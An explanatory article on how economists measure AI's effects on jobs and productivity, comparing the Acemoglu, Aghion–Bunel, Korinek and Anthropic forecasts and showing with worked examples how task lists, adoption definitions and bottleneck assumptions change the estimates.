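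The definition of AI adoption can change an estimate of AI's effect as much as it changes the adoption rate. Suppose 78 of 100 equally large firms use AI, 18 of them use it in a business function, and only those 18 cut jobs, by 5%. Comparing the 18 with the 22 firms that use no AI gives the correct 5%, but comparing all 78 with the 22 gives about 1.2%. Brookings warns in a review that findings may remain highly sensitive to such definitions until researchers agree on common ones.

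Even a firm that uses AI in a business function may not use it much. Among adopters in the Census survey, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms mainly buy AI subscriptions.

Executives report small effects so far. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. The American executives expected it to lower headcount by an average of 1.2% over the next three years. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and small companies were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs. These answers don't depend on occupation codes, but an executive can't observe how many people the firm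 would have hired without AI.

### Effects on firms that don't adopt

*AI and Labor Around the World*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarizes a critique by Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026). Chandar is an author of both papers. Besides selective adoption and poor measurement, the critique covers two problems that better adoption data can't solve: firms may react to AI before they adopt it, and adopters may affect everyone else.

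Suppose an accounting firm stops hiring trainees in 2024 because its partners expect AI to do the trainees' work by 2026. The firm counts as a non-adopter, so its lost jobs make adopters look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such hiring freezes would bias their estimates toward zero, and they list them as a possible cause of the fall in early-career jobs. Their finding therefore shows that the fall wasn't concentrated at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

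Competition can bias comparisons of adopters and non-adopters in either direction. If an adopter takes clients from a rival and grows from 100 to 110 employees while the rival shrinks from 100 to 90, the measured effect is +20 percentage points, although total employment hasn't changed. A translation agency that never adopted AI may also lose half its work and lay off translators because its customers now use AI themselves.

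Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers in several ways. The 11 occupations they studied held a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay. This is good evidence against large losses overall, though hours and earnings could still have shifted from young workers to older ones.

They also argue that adopters can affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. The translation agency is a counterexample, because its customers can stop buying translations without hiring or firing anyone. Spillovers already affect workloads too, since 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them extra work.

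### Where occupation codes remain

With data on adoption, researchers can make comparisons without using occupations' scores, but most still use occupation codes to describe the staff. Hampole and colleagues sorted employees into the 335 SOC codes that Revelio assigns, and gave each code O*NET's tasks. Their two statistics, mean exposure and concentration, therefore change when O*NET splits or merges tasks, as simpler exposure scores do. If O*NET listed job B's exposed task as two tasks, and all five tasks counted equally, mean exposure would rise from 0.30 to 0.42 and concentration from 0.12 to 0.15.

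Firms that adopt AI may also rename jobs, which can make an occupation seem to shrink even though nobody has left. Comparing occupations within the same firm doesn't correct this error.

Humlum and Vestergaard chose their 11 occupations partly because ISCO codes identify them clearly, so their sample leaves out jobs that fit the codes badly. The one clear effect they found in employment records also depends on the codes. By December 2024, chatbot users worked more hours in their latest occupation than similar non-users, by about 4% of a full-time job, because more of them had recently switched into it. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 points faster than those of other Danish workers.

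Some of these switches may only reflect new occupation codes for people whose work hardly changed. Chatbot use was less strongly linked to moving between workplaces than to changing occupation. Reclassification could explain this pattern, but so could promotions and transfers within a firm, and the faster pay growth suggests that many of the moves were real.

Tax records may let researchers track pay without relying on job titles. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links surveys of firms' AI use to W-2 forms, which American employers file for each worker. Its early results show exposed workers gaining relative to others. A W-2 records a worker's employer and earnings but not occupation, so a new job title can't alter the measured outcome. The researchers still need another source to determine which workers are exposed.

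## Productivity estimates built on task lists

Economists also use task lists to forecast how much AI will raise economy-wide productivity. They estimate the savings on individual tasks and add them up, using weights that come mostly from occupation data. An error in the task list or the weights therefore causes an error in the forecast.

### The formula

The method uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small saving in one activity in a well-functioning economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times the activity's share of GDP. If invoicing costs 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same labour and capital.

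Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. His formula multiplies four numbers:

gain = share of work in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of cost

The gain is in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The last number is included because AI saves labour but not the other costs of a task, such as offices and machines.

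Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate (23%), the average labor cost savings (27%) and labor's share of costs (53.5%). The 20% comes from the Eloundou ratings of O*NET tasks, the 23% from a study of costs, and the 27% from studies of AI's effect on workers.

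*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares his inputs with those of two other teams. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in 2024. Korinek, Jones and three co-authors used a similar one in 2026 for three scenarios that run to 2030.

| Forecast | Exposed | Adopted | Saving per task | Labour's share | Total gain |
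|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, and their totals come from a fuller model, so they differ slightly from the product of the four inputs.)

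Aghion and Bunel's forecast is about ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is 3 times as large, their adopted share 2.2 times and their saving 1.5 times. The exposed share, which comes from the task list, therefore explains more of the gap than either of the other inputs, although those two together explain slightly more.

Acemoglu's low figure also reflects when he wrote. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that firms were still slow to use AI in production.

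The saving per task can change the result even more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts the average productivity boost on a task at 175% and forecasts a gain of 20% over a decade. The formula gives the forecast figure if 175% is entered as the saving, with 20% of work affected and a labour share of 57%. But someone who produces 175% more per hour needs only 64% less time for a given task. With a saving of 64%, the same inputs give about 7%.

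### One calculation with different task lists

Suppose an economy has only office clerks, who earn 40% of all wages, and home-care aides, who earn 60%. The clerks' list has four tasks. A chatbot can halve the time for drafting letters, and extra software could do the same for compiling reports, but AI can't help with greeting visitors or sorting mail. The aides' list has five tasks, and AI can help with only one of them, writing care notes, where a chatbot alone can halve the time.

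With equal weights and half credit for tasks that need extra software, the clerks score 1.5/4 = 0.375 and the aides 1/5 = 0.20. The exposed share of work is then

0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.27

Multiplying this by Acemoglu's other three inputs gives 0.27 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.90% over ten years. The next table changes only the choices about task lists. In the time-weighted row, clerks spend 10% of their time on letters and 30% on reports, and aides spend 5% on notes.

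| Choice | Clerks | Aides | Exposed share of work | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.375 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.90% |
| No credit for tasks that need extra software | 0.25 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.73% |
| Full credit for those tasks | 0.50 | 0.20 | 32% | 1.06% |
| Weight tasks by working time | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13% | 0.43% |
| Add a missing clerks' task, answering e-mails (exposed) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 32% | 1.06% |
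| Count care notes as unexposed because they are rare in usage logs | 0.375 | 0 | 15% | 0.50% |

The highest forecast is about 2.5 times the lowest, although nobody in this economy works differently from one row to the next.

The range is wider with real ratings. In the 2023 ratings, average exposure was 0.15 with no credit for extra software and 0.56 with full credit, as Mouchel and colleagues calculated. With Acemoglu's other inputs, these give ten-year gains of about 0.5% and 1.9%. (The comparison is rough, because those averages weight occupations by workers and not by wages.)

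Weighting tasks by time can also change which jobs look most affected. Anthropic calculated how much of each occupation's working day Claude could complete successfully. People use Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the job, so the occupation has one of the highest scores. Microbiologists score lower than a count of their tasks would suggest, because people use Claude for half of those tasks but not for the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

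### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the exposure ratings with time savings estimated from 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated how long the work in each conversation took with AI and how long a skilled professional would have needed without it. The median saving across O*NET tasks was 81%. Claude also estimated the share of working time each occupation spends on each task, such as 23% for programmers writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted occupations by their share of total wages and assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in the sample.

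If every firm adopts the AI of 2025 within ten years, these figures imply that US labour productivity, or output per hour, will grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. The corresponding gain in total factor productivity is about 1.1 points a year, more than 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. Most of the difference comes from assuming universal adoption and much larger savings per task. Anthropic describes the figure as an illustration based on current use, not a prediction.

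The time savings are the weakest part of these estimates. When Claude estimated how long 1,000 software tasks had taken, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, not far below the developers' own 0.50. But that comparison tests only the estimates of time needed without AI. The savings estimates also leave out work people do after the chat, such as checking and correcting the answer. Randomized trials have found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found that AI increased the time taken.

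Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million conversations. Counting only tasks that appeared in at least 200 conversations, it again got 1.8 points a year. This does not confirm the first estimate, since Anthropic chose the threshold because it reproduced that result. Lowering the threshold to 15 conversations raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. After ten years, an extra 1.8 points a year would make output per hour about 20% higher than otherwise, and 5 points would make it about 63% higher.

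The threshold matters so much because a task counts either fully or not at all. If everyone is assumed to adopt AI, 15 conversations about drafting a lease are enough to give everyone who drafts leases the full saving, while a stricter threshold gives them none. Neither result reflects a sensible guess at how many people will use AI for the task.

The January report also adjusted for failures by multiplying each task's saving by Claude's estimated success rate, which lowered the gain to 1.2 points a year for ordinary chats and 1.0 for traffic from firms' own software. This correction is probably too small. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI, which succeeds two times out of three. Anthropic's method gives an average of about 20 minutes. If the worker has to do the task by hand whenever AI fails, the average is 12 minutes plus a third of an hour, or 32 minutes. The method suits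 workers who know in advance which parts AI will get right.

### One slow task can hold up the rest

The basic calculation treats tasks as independent. Suppose a home inspector works 40 hours a week and spends an hour visiting each house and an hour writing each report, so she finishes 20 houses a week. If AI cuts each report to 12 minutes, each house takes 72 minutes and she can finish 33 a week.

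Suppose a worker spends half her time visiting 20 houses a week and the other half writing reports on them, and AI makes the writing five times faster. Anthropic's main method averages the logarithms of the speedups, weighted by time, so it multiplies her output by the square root of 5, or about 2.2. That would be 45 houses a week, but she could visit only 40 even if she wrote no reports. The estimate is too high because the method implicitly treats extra reports as a substitute for missing visits.

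Acemoglu's formula uses the plain saving instead. It gives 80% of half her time, or 40%, which is correct for this inspector. The two methods nearly agree for small savings, since a saving of 27% is 0.31 in logarithms, but a saving of 80% is 1.61, twice the plain figure. Part of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from an assumption about how tasks fit together, which O*NET doesn't record.

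Anthropic tested this assumption by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. An elasticity of 1 gives the main estimate of 1.8 points a year. At 0.5, where slow tasks hold back the others, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Accounting for failures at that elasticity lowers the gain to 0.8 for chats and 0.6 for firms' software. At 1.5, where workers can specialize in what AI speeds up most, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

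Nobody knows the right elasticity, and it probably differs between occupations. The test also covers only tasks within one occupation, so it misses bottlenecks between occupations, such as when lawyers have to check what paralegals draft.

### Freed time and new tasks

The inspector's output rises only if she spends the 16 hours that AI saves her on more inspections. If there are no more houses to inspect and her employer keeps paying her for 40 hours, her output per hour doesn't change. Hampole and colleagues found that employment holds up better where AI exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, which suggests that many workers shift their effort to other useful work.

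When time shifts between tasks, the old task weights also become wrong. Reports used to take half of the inspector's time and now take 12 of the 72 minutes she spends on each house, or 17%. If better AI halves the time for a report again, she saves 6 minutes per house, or about 8%. A forecast that still gave reports a weight of 50% would put the saving at 25%. Since O*NET takes around nine years to resurvey every occupation, forecasters can easily estimate the effects of next year's AI with outdated weights.

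A task list written before AI gives no weight to the tasks AI creates. If the inspector has to spend 10 minutes checking each AI-written report, she finishes 29 houses a week instead of 33, but a forecast based on the old list leaves out the checking and is too high. A forecast can also be too low, because the list gives no value to a new service, such as a maintenance plan that AI lets her sell with each inspection. Interviews have found dozens of ordinary tasks that O*NET lacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that its task descriptions rarely include judgment, relationships or unwritten knowledge. Its method also ignores any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which could eventually matter more than savings on existing tasks.

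### Gains within one occupation code

Forecasts usually apply the same saving to everyone who does a task. The best-known evidence against this is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

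Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced and skilled hardly gained. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, since the company had trained it on their conversations. In the version published in 2025, the average gain is 15%, and the best agents worked slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

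All these agents have the same occupation code, so the average gain depends on who works at a company. If novices gain 34% and everyone else gains nothing, a call center where 40% of agents are novices gains 13.6% on average, and one where 10% are novices gains 3.4%. Acemoglu's forecast for the American economy uses a saving of 27%, the average of the 14% from this study and 40% from an experiment on writing, so a different mix of novices at one company would have changed his forecast.

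Bick and colleagues avoid part of the problem by adding up the gains task by task:

gain = ω₁a₁g₁ + ω₂a₂g₂ + …

Here ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is the gain for those who do. Suppose two tasks each make up half of all work. In the first, 60% use AI and gain 40%, and in the second, 10% use it and gain 10%. Multiplying ω, a and g for each task and adding the results gives 12.5%. Multiplying the average adoption rate (35%) by the average gain (25%) gives 8.75%, because the averages hide that people use AI more in the task where it helps more. Averaging within a task can cause the same underestimate if the workers who gain most are also the most likely to use AI.

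They use the equation to separate four ways the gain could grow. Workers who learn to use AI for one task may extend it to others, which raises a. Removing obstacles would also raise a, for example with systems that meet the privacy rules for medical records. Better AI raises g for people who already use it and makes it worthwhile for others to start. Work may also move toward or away from the tasks that AI speeds up, which changes ω, though the equation doesn't determine the direction.

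These changes multiply. If adoption of AI for a task rises from 30% to 60% and the gain per user from 20% to 30%, the overall gain on the task triples, from 6% to 18%. A forecast that holds AI fixed at one year's level, as Anthropic's did by design, misses most of this gain. Forecasters also need the survey's adoption rates or similar data, because conversation logs show how AI use is divided among tasks but not how much of all work involves AI.

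### Official productivity statistics

Government statisticians calculate labour productivity by dividing output by hours worked, which requires no occupation codes, task lists or ratings. But the result combines the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to recent productivity growth. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report from July, quotes Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, who puts US labour productivity growth at an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no contribution from AI. He calculates that the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which fell in 2026.

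Labor productivity can rise without any gain in total factor productivity when workers have more equipment. If capital per hour grows by 3% and capital's share of cost is 40%, output per hour rises by 1.2%. Spending on data centers could therefore raise output per hour even if office workers saved no time.

Economists at the Federal Reserve are closer to Mihov's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread, but they expect large effects eventually. Companies are more confident and increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

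Furman attributes the weak totals to firms being at different stages of adopting AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it, which adds hours before it adds output. Most have not used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have found uses that raise their productivity a lot. In national figures, the first group's losses offset some of the last group's gains.

His half-point estimate is also small compared with the time workers say they save, which Meng and Chen put at between 1.4% and 2.2% of working hours. The two figures are compatible if workers spend much of the saved time on things that don't add to measured output, or if they overestimate the saving.

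Official statistics can at least test the most extreme forecasts. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total factor productivity grows by an extra 2.1 percentage points a year until 2030. That would roughly double the recent growth rate of output per hour and be easy to detect. Acemoglu forecasts only 0.07 extra points a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations and later revisions of the data.
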